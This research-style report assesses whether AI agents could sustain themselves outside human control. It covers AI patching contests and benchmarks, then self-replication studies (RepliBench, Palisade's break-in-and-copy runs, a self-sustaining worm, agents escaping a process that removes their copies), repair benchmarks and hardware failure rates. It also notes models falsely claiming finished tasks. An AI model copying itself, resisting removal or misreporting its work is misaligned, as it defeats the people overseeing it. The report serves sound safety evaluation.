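The scores fit these accounts. For 24 rounds in a row near the end, Mayhem earned exactly what fuzyll calculates for a machine that did nothing. It had built its whole lead over such a machine in the first 38 rounds. Mayhem finished with 270,042 points, while doing nothing would have earned 258,500, enough for third place. The 258,500 figure may be too high, because some exploits that failed against patched rivals might have worked against an unpatched machine.

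The machine that won the contest couldn't fix whatever had stopped it, because its builders had designed it to repair the programs DARPA supplied, not its own software. This is good evidence that a system can patch other software without being able to repair itself. It is weaker evidence about today's models, which can at least try to apply the same general skill to an unfamiliar fault.

Mayhem also used a defense that takes no skill at attacking. Before finding any flaw in a program, it added general protections that make many kinds of attack harder, which Brumley compares to seatbelts. An AI system could protect itself this way without being able to break into anything.

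### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, let the machines use language models. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. On average they submitted a patch in 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task. (DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70.)

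The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the competition's records and the systems' code and counted 25 such flaws, 12 of which the systems patched.

Most systems wrote a patch only after they had an input that triggered the flaw. Four flaws in one program for handling PDF files went unpatched because no system had triggered them. Several teams found flaws in a library for reading office documents, but none produced a valid patch for any of its seven planted flaws. One system, BugBuster, came second at proving that flaws existed but second to last at patching. A bug in the part that submitted its patches caused the low patching score, so the score isn't evidence that BugBuster was bad at writing them.

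Reliability decided much of the ranking. The winner, Atlantis, scored 392.8 points, and Buttercup came second with 219.4. Buttercup and the third-placed system, RoboDuck, stopped working after the third and fourth of seven phases, respectively. Atlantis gained most of its advantage after that. RoboDuck would have come second without a penalty for inaccurate submissions. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed.

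A single basic technique could find about half of the planted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that a system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. As in 2016, some of the systems that were best at patching couldn't keep themselves running until the end of the contest.

### Patches that stop the crash and miss the flaw

Zhang, Park and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, and had two reviewers check its patches by hand. Of the 53 patches that had passed the automatic checks, 20 were still wrong. One such patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colors along the edges of pictures.

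Newer models still make such mistakes. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, each supplied with an input that crashed the program. It then checked each patch against other inputs that triggered the same flaw, ordinary inputs and the project's own tests. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the supplied crash in 97.2% of tasks but properly fixed the flaw in only 59.2%. The averages across all agents were 83.1% and 45.3%.

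About half of the Codex patches that stopped the supplied crash but still failed had added a check near where the program crashed and left other routes to the same flaw open. That would be a poor defense for a runaway agent, because an attacker who failed once could try a slightly different input. Other patches stopped the crash by breaking something else. Buttercup prevented one crash by deleting the feature in which it occurred. An agent that did this to its own software might shut out an intruder but lose the ability to browse the web.

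A patching score can also reflect memory. On an older benchmark built from public flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled human developers' published fixes. A model that reproduces a known fix may not understand the flaw, so its success is not evidence that it could exploit an unfamiliar one. For *PatchBench*, the researchers moved old flaws into newer code and altered the surrounding code, and close copies almost disappeared.

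Maintainers may reject a patch that works. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a top score of 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2. The test covers code changes in general, so it doesn't directly measure security work. It may also understate how well a model could repair itself, since a runaway agent could use a working patch that a maintainer would reject.

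Mathematical proof offers a way around some of these difficulties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. A computer can check these proofs. One property proved is that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This kind of work used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

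A proof can establish that a patch missed no variant of the flaw, at least within the limits the proof covers. Writing proofs is also a more purely defensive skill than finding bugs, though it has some use for attackers because a proof that keeps failing can indicate a real flaw.

### The same models on both sides

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agents on both attacking and patching software, which is the most direct way to see whether the skills go together. It used 40 real flaws for which organizations had paid rewards. In the first task, an agent had to find a flaw by itself and write an exploit to prove it. In the other two, the researchers described a flaw and asked the agent to exploit it or patch it. Each agent had up to three attempts.

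| Agent | Found a flaw | Exploited a given flaw | Patched a given flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI (o3) | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI (o4-mini) | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom agent (o3) | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom agent (GPT-4.1) | 0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
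| Custom agent (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

The two skills at first seem almost unrelated. The agent running o4-mini tied for first place at patching and came last at exploiting. Across all eight agents, the correlation between exploit and patch scores is 0.12, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

Much of this comes from the agent software. The first three agents are commercial coding products with tools for editing files, which help with patches more than with exploits. The other five share one simple program, and among them the correlation is 0.80. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex CLI but only 35% in the custom agent, while its exploit scores differed by just 10 points. Five agents are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern is what we would expect if general coding skill helped with both jobs and the tools favored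 one of them.

The Codex CLI agents refused to continue on safety grounds 11% to 14% of the time, while the other agents almost never did. These refusals reflect willingness rather than ability, and they probably lowered the Codex CLI agents' exploit scores more than their patch scores.

A larger test had similar results. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) first had agents patch flaws after giving them an input that triggered a crash. In a harder version, agents had to find a flaw and produce such an input themselves, which is an important step toward an exploit but not a complete attack. On 615 flaws, GPT-5.2-Codex found the most (30.2%) but patched the fewest (58.5%). Claude Opus 4.5 patched the most (82.3%) but found only 24.9%. More than half of its runs hit the $10 spending limit, so it might have found more with a higher limit.

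Shi and colleagues then tested three newer models on a larger set of 920 flaws. The models patched 83.0% to 87.1% of the flaws and found 39.7% to 67.9%, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest on both. The two sets of flaws differ somewhat, but both scores rose a lot. Models released at about the same time may rank differently at finding and patching, but newer models tend to be better at both.

By then, however, the patching scores had become less informative. Without the spending limit, Claude Opus 4.6's finding score rose from 39.7% to 66.3%, but its patching score stayed near 84%, rising by less than two points.

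Finding flaws is also the bottleneck for smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) left patching out of its tests because an earlier study had found that GPT-5.2 could patch 90.2% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken. The best agent at finding flaws earned 47.5% of the available points.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested finding and patching together on a wider range of flaws. Their agents received a program and a description of the threats it faced, but no hint of what was wrong, where, or in how many places. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67.1% of 250 tasks at the first attempt and on 79.2% within four attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 57.6% at the first attempt and cost four cents per attempt. The researchers didn't ask the agents to attack anything, but the agents had to find the flaws themselves,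 so this score is better evidence of attacking skill than a score for patching alone.

### Found by the thousand, patched by the hundred

In at least one model, Claude Mythos Preview, great skill at finding software flaws came with skill at attacking. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to the model so they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The same update cites two benchmarks on which Mythos Preview was the best model at developing exploits. It was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks.

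Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. These were the totals on November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reports had fallen since October because the company found that many were duplicates.

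Only 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. In May the figure for serious flaws was 14%, or 75 out of 530. That worried Schneier, who wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number: maintainers normally get 90 days to respond and most of that time remained, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason is less convincing in November than it was in May, although some of the reports were only days old in November.

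Like the unfixed flaw behind Newport's joke, the gap mainly reflects how much time people have, so it isn't evidence that Claude is bad at patching. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and they have to check each report and decide how to fix it. Companies working on their own code can go much faster. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. A runaway agent would be more like those companies, since it wouldn't need anyone's permission to change its own software.

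### Whether a warning sign penalizes defenders

If evaluators count patching as a sign of danger, they may discourage work that makes everyone safer. A developer whose model scores well might face restrictions, which would give it a reason to neglect patching or keep the results private. Maintainers of widely used software would then lose help they badly need. Zhang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that security agents can help attackers as well as defenders, but they still published *BountyBench*. They argue that it adds little risk beyond that of earlier work, that regulators need evidence, and that tests of patching favor defenders.

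This objection is persuasive when testers tell the model what to fix. In an invented example, 90% of models capable of serious attacks pass such a test, and so do 70% of other models. Passing then multiplies the odds that a model is capable of serious attacks by only about 1.3. If the pass rates for an exploit test are 90% and 10%, passing it multiplies the odds by nine. When testers can measure attacking ability directly, there is little reason to burden defenders for much weaker evidence.

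When the model has to find the flaw itself, a test that presents the job as defense can reveal an ability that an attack test misses, partly because of refusals. A model may decline to write an exploit but agree to check the same program for security problems. Its attack score would then be low even if it was excellent at finding flaws, and someone might later get around the refusal or, if the weights are public, train it away.

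A warning doesn't have to keep a model from defenders, either. In May Anthropic was holding Mythos-class models back from the public because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards, but its Glasswing partners were already using one to fix their software. This approach puts everyone outside the program at a disadvantage. A small open-source project, for example, had to wait for Anthropic to scan its code, while attackers might soon get a similar model from somebody else.

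### A patch has to reach the machine

Even a perfect patch protects only the computers it is installed on. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI's and Google's models.

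Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

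Suppose a flaw affects a million servers, and each day owners patch 20% of those still vulnerable. About 328,000 servers are still vulnerable after five days, and about 1,200 after 30 days. The quality of the patch makes no difference to these numbers. The Conficker worm, for example, spread through a flaw that already had a patch.

Installing someone else's patch takes far less skill than writing one. A runaway agent on an ordinary server could let an automatic updater install most patches, and would have to write its own mainly for any part of its agent software that nobody else maintained. Installing updates promptly stops many attacks that rely on known weaknesses, like those the NCSC described. An agent could therefore defend itself fairly well against common attacks without being very good at finding flaws. It would need that skill, which attackers also need, to defend against an opponent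 who had found a flaw that nobody had patched yet.

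## Can present AI systems keep themselves running?

An AI agent stops running when the hosting company closes its account, even if its server is perfectly patched. To keep going, it would need to get another computer, put a working copy of itself there, and fix whatever went wrong. Researchers have tested these abilities, but mostly one at a time and with nobody trying to stop the agent. Agents have become much better at copying themselves since 2025, but there is far less evidence that the copies would keep running.

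### RepliBench, the 2025 baseline

AISI designed RepliBench by working out what an agent would have to do to replicate and dividing that into smaller tasks. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks, grouped under the four abilities named in section 1. One family tests whether an agent can open an account with a cloud provider, and another tests whether it can get past an identity check. Where possible, the tasks used simulated companies instead of real ones.

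One of the four is persistence, which here means keeping access to the new computers and staying out of human control for extended periods. In AISI's example of a persistence task, an agent must build software to a fixed specification for directing a network of machines. An agent might need such software to persist, but building it doesn't show that the agent can keep its access or avoid human control for long.

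The best of the seven models tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model needs to succeed on only 6.7% of them to score 50%. Allowing ten attempts is a sensible way to look for a dangerous ability, since an agent may get many tries. But some steps don't allow that many, because the first failure would alert somebody.

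Models did best on well-defined jobs such as renting a suitable server. They failed the identity check completely and had trouble setting up lasting deployments from scratch. The models may be more capable than some of these failures suggest. AISI saw some models claim to have finished tasks they hadn't started, and others refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives newer figures for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at setting themselves up on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent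 with a 60% chance at each of four steps, and no retries, would complete all four only 13% of the time. Those models are now well over a year old, though, and success rates were rising steeply.

### Palisade's copies

Palisade Research tested several of the steps together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an agent on one machine had to break into a second machine, copy a model's weights and agent software onto it, and start them up. A run succeeded when the copy answered a request.

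| Model directing the run | Weights it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 56% |
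| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 19% |

Only the Qwen runs were self-replication in the full sense. The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy themselves, because their weights stay with the companies that own them, so they copied an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family instead. If Opus 4.6 had been trying to persist this way, what remained would have been a Qwen model that succeeded at the same task less than a quarter as often as Opus did.

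Opus 4.5 started a copy in 26 runs but got a response from it in only six. Opus 4.6 got a response in 29 runs out of 34. Getting newly started software to respond is close to ordinary self-repair, and it was the stage where Opus 4.6 improved most. The counts don't explain why most of the Opus 4.5 copies didn't respond.

In a separate run, researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. Each new copy had to break into the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes a step, before the researchers ended it. This is good evidence that the copies worked, but no copy had to survive an attempt to remove it or fix a fault that appeared after it started running.

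The target machines were also easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defenses, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

This obstacle matters a great deal for the copying argument in section 2, because a copy can only use machines that it finds. With one attempt an hour and a one-in-three success rate, a copy would make eight new copies a day. In section 2's example, 0.1 a day was enough to outgrow losses of 5% a day. But if each copy found a suitable machine less than about once a week, the same success rate wouldn't be enough to replace those losses. Palisade didn't test how often an agent would find one, so we can't tell from its success rates whether a population of copies would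 grow or die out.

Outside experts found the result less impressive than the headlines suggested. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, told Live Science that the agent had performed "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at a business school, called it "a worm with a planner attached", though he thought the rate of improvement was new. Watkins also said that a large model would be harder to copy unnoticed than a small worm, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious.

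Air and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could in principle notice the transfers, which were about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model. They add that organizations working with AI routinely move large models, and cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. Watkins's objection is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for AI companies and research centers, which own many of the machines that can run a large model.

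The experts also pointed out that the researchers had told the models to replicate. This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as evidence that the models would replicate without being told to, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that they can replicate, and a criminal could give them the same instruction.

### What "self-sustaining" meant for a laboratory worm

Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions built a worm that they called "self-sustaining" because it ran an open-weight model on the computers it had broken into. Whoever released it would therefore have paid nothing for the computing, and it had no account that an AI company could close.

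The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without human direction, on an isolated network of 33 machines in which they had planted common flaws. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, and the longest chain of copies was seven generations. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training data ended. A traditional worm cannot do this because it carries a fixed list of flaws.

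The worm kept working for a week, much longer than Palisade's chain lasted. But the main results measure how far it spread, not how long it would survive a clean-up. The researchers gave it no means of hiding, partly to avoid building something useful to criminals. "Self-sustaining" therefore refers to the worm's supply of computing power and doesn't imply that it could repair itself or resist removal.

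That supply was also a possible weakness. Only machines with a suitable graphics processor could run the model, and copies on smaller devices sent their requests to one of those machines. Guan and colleagues say that removing any single machine would not stop the worm, but defenders might be able to stop it by cleaning only the machines that ran the model. If four of 20 infected machines ran it, cleaning those four would leave the other 16 copies without a model to direct them.

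In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. One small model got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. In a simplified test of the whole replication process, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials.

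The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out the limits of the eight-device test. The devices required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because they were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, said the experiments showed no self-replication. That fairly describes the eight-device test, since the model stayed on its server. Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success and call their timing a rough estimate.

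The Conficker worm lasted for years on neglected computers, while a large AI model needs expensive machines that people watch closely. The direction of the research still weakens that reassurance, because a model that could run on a device such as an oven, which few people would check for intruders, might benefit from the same neglect.

It would be very slow, though. Zhou and Freeman split a mid-sized model across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second. At that speed, a repair that required 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take seven hours. They expect the number of copies of such a system to take days to double. If it doubled every five days, for example, defenders would need to remove more than about 13% of the copies each day to shrink the population.

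### Copying without escaping

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Shanghai AI Laboratory told each agent that it was providing a service on a cluster of machines and had to keep the service available. A background process repeatedly shut down running copies of the service to free up resources.

An agent could respond by starting more copies in the same group, but the process would keep shrinking that group. Setting up a new, separate group worked because the process would not affect it. The researchers recorded whether the agent noticed the losses, decided to act, started at least one copy, and finally set up a separate group.

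| Model | Started at least one copy | Set up a separate group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% |

Of the 21 models and settings tested, 14 never made the required move, although 11 of those 14 started copies in at least some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied itself less often than many others but had the highest escape rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three copies in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%. Outside a laboratory, copying without escaping could make an agent more conspicuous without making it harder to remove.

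The failures are a practical example of the shared weakness discussed in section 2. All the copies in the original group were exposed to the same process, so adding more only delayed the loss of them all. To escape, the agent had to work out what was removing the copies and what new ones needed to do differently. A score for copying alone would not have measured this ability.

The zeros may understate what models can do. The models in this test date from 2024 to mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since. The percentages are also all multiples of ten, which suggests ten runs per model. If so, a model that never escaped could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. On the other hand, the opponent was about as weak as possible. It didn't look for the new group or change its methods. The agent could also start copies with the cluster's own management tools.

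The laboratory had run an easier test for the 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in which the agent had to keep a busy service responding and its instructions didn't mention copying. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents in a similar way and found that self-replication risks were common under realistic pressure. Both studies mainly measure propensity, meaning whether agents copy themselves without being asked. An agent could copy itself in every run and still be removed within a day by someone trying to remove it.

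### Repairing a running service

The closest tests of ordinary self-repair come from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services available. ITBench, an early benchmark, gave agents a live system with a simulated failure. According to Clark and colleagues, its problems were too simple, because most were in the application itself and the agent usually faced one fault in an otherwise healthy system.

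The SREGym benchmark adds faults in the operating system and hardware, such as a damaged section of a disk, as well as harmless glitches that can distract the agent. Some failures continue after their original cause is gone. In one problem, a brief overload makes requests time out, the programs all retry at once, and the retries keep the system overloaded. Restoring the system then requires changing how the programs retry.

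Agents correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the problems and fixed 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model. They were strong on application faults and much weaker on other kinds, with end-to-end results differing by up to 40%. When several faults occurred together, they tended to find part of the problem and stop. An agent maintaining its own server could not choose which faults occurred, so its weaker areas would matter more than its average score suggests.

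Tian and colleagues tested agents under continuous faults. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, but this overstates how much the agents repaired. Agents earn a third of the credit for connecting a fault with the alerts it causes, a third for tracing it to its source, and a third for repairing it in time, so an agent could score 66.7 without repairing anything. On one test application, the best agent completed all three steps for one of 57 faults, and for two of 59 with a different model.

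No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The method that reached 2.4% was a fixed-rule program that used no language model, and it came second overall. As faults accumulated, most of the agents wrote many more incident reports but took few more actions. With one of the two models, four agents made the service at least 24% worse for users than if they had done nothing.

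These results probably understate what an agent could do with more time. Successful repairs took a median of about 7 to 13 minutes, depending on the method, while the benchmark automatically removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. In one case Claude Code identified the right service and tried three remedies before reaching the correct one, about two minutes before the fault disappeared. That was too late to count but might have been soon enough for a real website. One agent completed all three steps for 16.7% of faults when a run had only five, and for none under the full load, though the shorter runs also differed in other ways. Tian and colleagues also used fairly cheap models and spent under $8 a run.

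The agent in these benchmarks is separate from the service it repairs, a limitation that works in the opposite direction. In Tian and colleagues' test, the benchmark software starts the agent afresh every two minutes, however badly the service is running. The agent also keeps its notes from one turn to the next. An agent running on the broken machine would have no such help. If the fault stopped the agent, something else would have to restart it.

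Copying and repair would help each other most if copies could restore one another. Suppose two copies on different machines each have an independent 5% chance of failing on any day, and a surviving copy always restores its partner by the next day. The pair is lost only if both fail on the same day, a 0.25% chance. Their chance of lasting 30 days is then 93%, compared with 21% for a single copy that nobody restores. Adding a 1% daily chance of something that stops both at once would lower the pair's chance to 69%. The calculation assumes perfect repairs, which the benchmark results give no reason to expect, but it shows that testing copying and repair separately could miss an agent's ability to last.

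### From half an hour to 27 hours

To run without people for weeks, an agent must also be able to finish long tasks. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that agents couldn't yet do this, partly because of the half-hour limit on reliable programming work (section 4). METR's measurements have risen considerably since then.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

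METR has since added longer and harder tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time held up well but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour estimate could therefore mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

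The 27-hour and half-hour figures cannot be compared directly, because the 27-hour time horizon requires success only half the time, while the half-hour figure from February was for tasks that agents completed reliably. If the length of reliable tasks also doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about three hours by November. That is still a large increase in nine months, and three hours is long enough for many server repairs.

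A 27-hour time horizon refers to how long a task would take a person. The agent may finish much faster, so the figure also doesn't mean that it can run unattended for 27 hours. An agent that watches over a quiet website for a month may do only a few minutes of work a day, but it has to get nearly everything right, as the calculation in section 1 showed. A measure based on succeeding half the time is a poor guide to whether an agent is that reliable.

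Progress has also been less even on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Staying out of human control would also require a lot of judgment. For example, an agent might have to decide whether a new customer was really an investigator, and it might not discover a mistake until its server was shut down.

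The February judgment therefore needs partial revision. Agents can now do software work that would take a person more than a day, so we can no longer rely much on them being unable to sustain long technical work. The argument that they couldn't last on their own has to depend on their reliability, their judgment and how they would fare against people trying to remove them. We know much less about these from the published tests.

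The table below lists what the main result of each test depended on. None of the tests required an agent to repair the system it was running on while someone was trying to remove it. The *OpenLife* trial ran for about twelve weeks, longer than any of these tests, but people repaired failures throughout.

| Test | Copying | Lasting | Repairing | Resisting removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench (AISI) | Yes, as separate tasks | Partly, through tasks such as building control software | No | Partly, in simplified tasks |
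| Palisade's experiment (Air and colleagues) | Yes, from break-in to working copy | Only until the copy answered, or made the next copy | No, apart from getting the copy to work | No |
| Laboratory worm (Guan and colleagues) | Yes | Spread over seven days, with no clean-up | No | No |
| Small devices (Zhou and Freeman) | Yes, with the directing model on a separate server | No | No | No |
| Shanghai test (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, with the cluster's own tools | Only until a separate group existed | No | Yes, against a simple automatic process |
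| SREGym (Clark and colleagues) | No | No, one problem at a time | Yes, on a separate system | No |
| SRE-Marathon (Tian and colleagues) | No | About 90 minutes of continuous work | Yes, on a separate system | No |
| Time horizons (METR) | No | No, they measure the length of human work | Only as far as software tasks resemble repairs | No |

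## How much does AI depend on people to maintain its hardware?

An AI agent can restart a crashed program, but today it needs a technician to replace a server's burnt-out power supply. How much this limits an AI system acting alone depends on how often hardware breaks and how long the system can keep running on the hardware that still works.

### Failures in large clusters

The best figures come from companies that train large models. A training job uses thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), and a fault in one can stop the whole job, so these companies count faults carefully. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Hardware problems caused about 78% of them, but only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

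*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job about twice that size. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and hardware again caused 78% of them. Llama 3's rate works out to about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server.

These interruptions are frequent mainly because the jobs are so large. At the newer rate, an agent running its model on one server would average 435 days between interruptions. It would have about a 5% chance of a hardware-related interruption in its first month and a 48% chance within a year. A neglected server would probably do worse, since Meta quickly removes faulty GPUs. New types of chip also fail more often. Microsoft's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of recently introduced chips that at first had 5.5 disruptions a day among some 1,600 chips, more than ten times Meta's rate per chip.

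### What software can work around

Many failures leave the machine usable. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7% and 73% of failures. The rates differ too much for either to be a reliable estimate for another cluster.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the company Lablup, describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of the failures came with a GPU error code, and the recommended response for each code is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Software can do all of these, although an agent running on the broken server would need something else to start it again afterwards.

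However, a restart often isn't enough. On Lablup's cluster, automatic retries resumed training in only four of 12 cases. Manual recovery succeeded even less often, in 12.5% of cases, though people may have had the harder ones. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use.

The worst faults for an agent may be those in which a chip keeps running but produces wrong results. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs responsible for one such fault. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. An agent whose chips were miscalculating would have to use those same chips to diagnose the fault.

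Operators usually deal with a broken machine by no longer using it. Microsoft's software automatically got jobs running again on healthy machines after 43% of hardware failures in March 2025 and 98% in July, and average recovery time fell from two and a half hours to under ten minutes. The broken machines still had to wait for repair, mostly on an outside servicing team's schedule, and users kept about 5% of the chips in reserve. The 98% recovery rate is therefore good evidence that software can keep a job going through a hardware failure, but it doesn't show how long the cluster would last without technicians.

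### A data center that nobody repairs

A rough estimate is possible from failure rates. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports a calculation that if GPUs fail as often as they did in Llama 3's training, about 9% fail each year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher figure from IBM, which had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If every failure is permanent and nobody fixes anything, this much of the hardware is left:

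| Failure rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| 2% a month | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| 5% a month | 54% | 16% | 5% |

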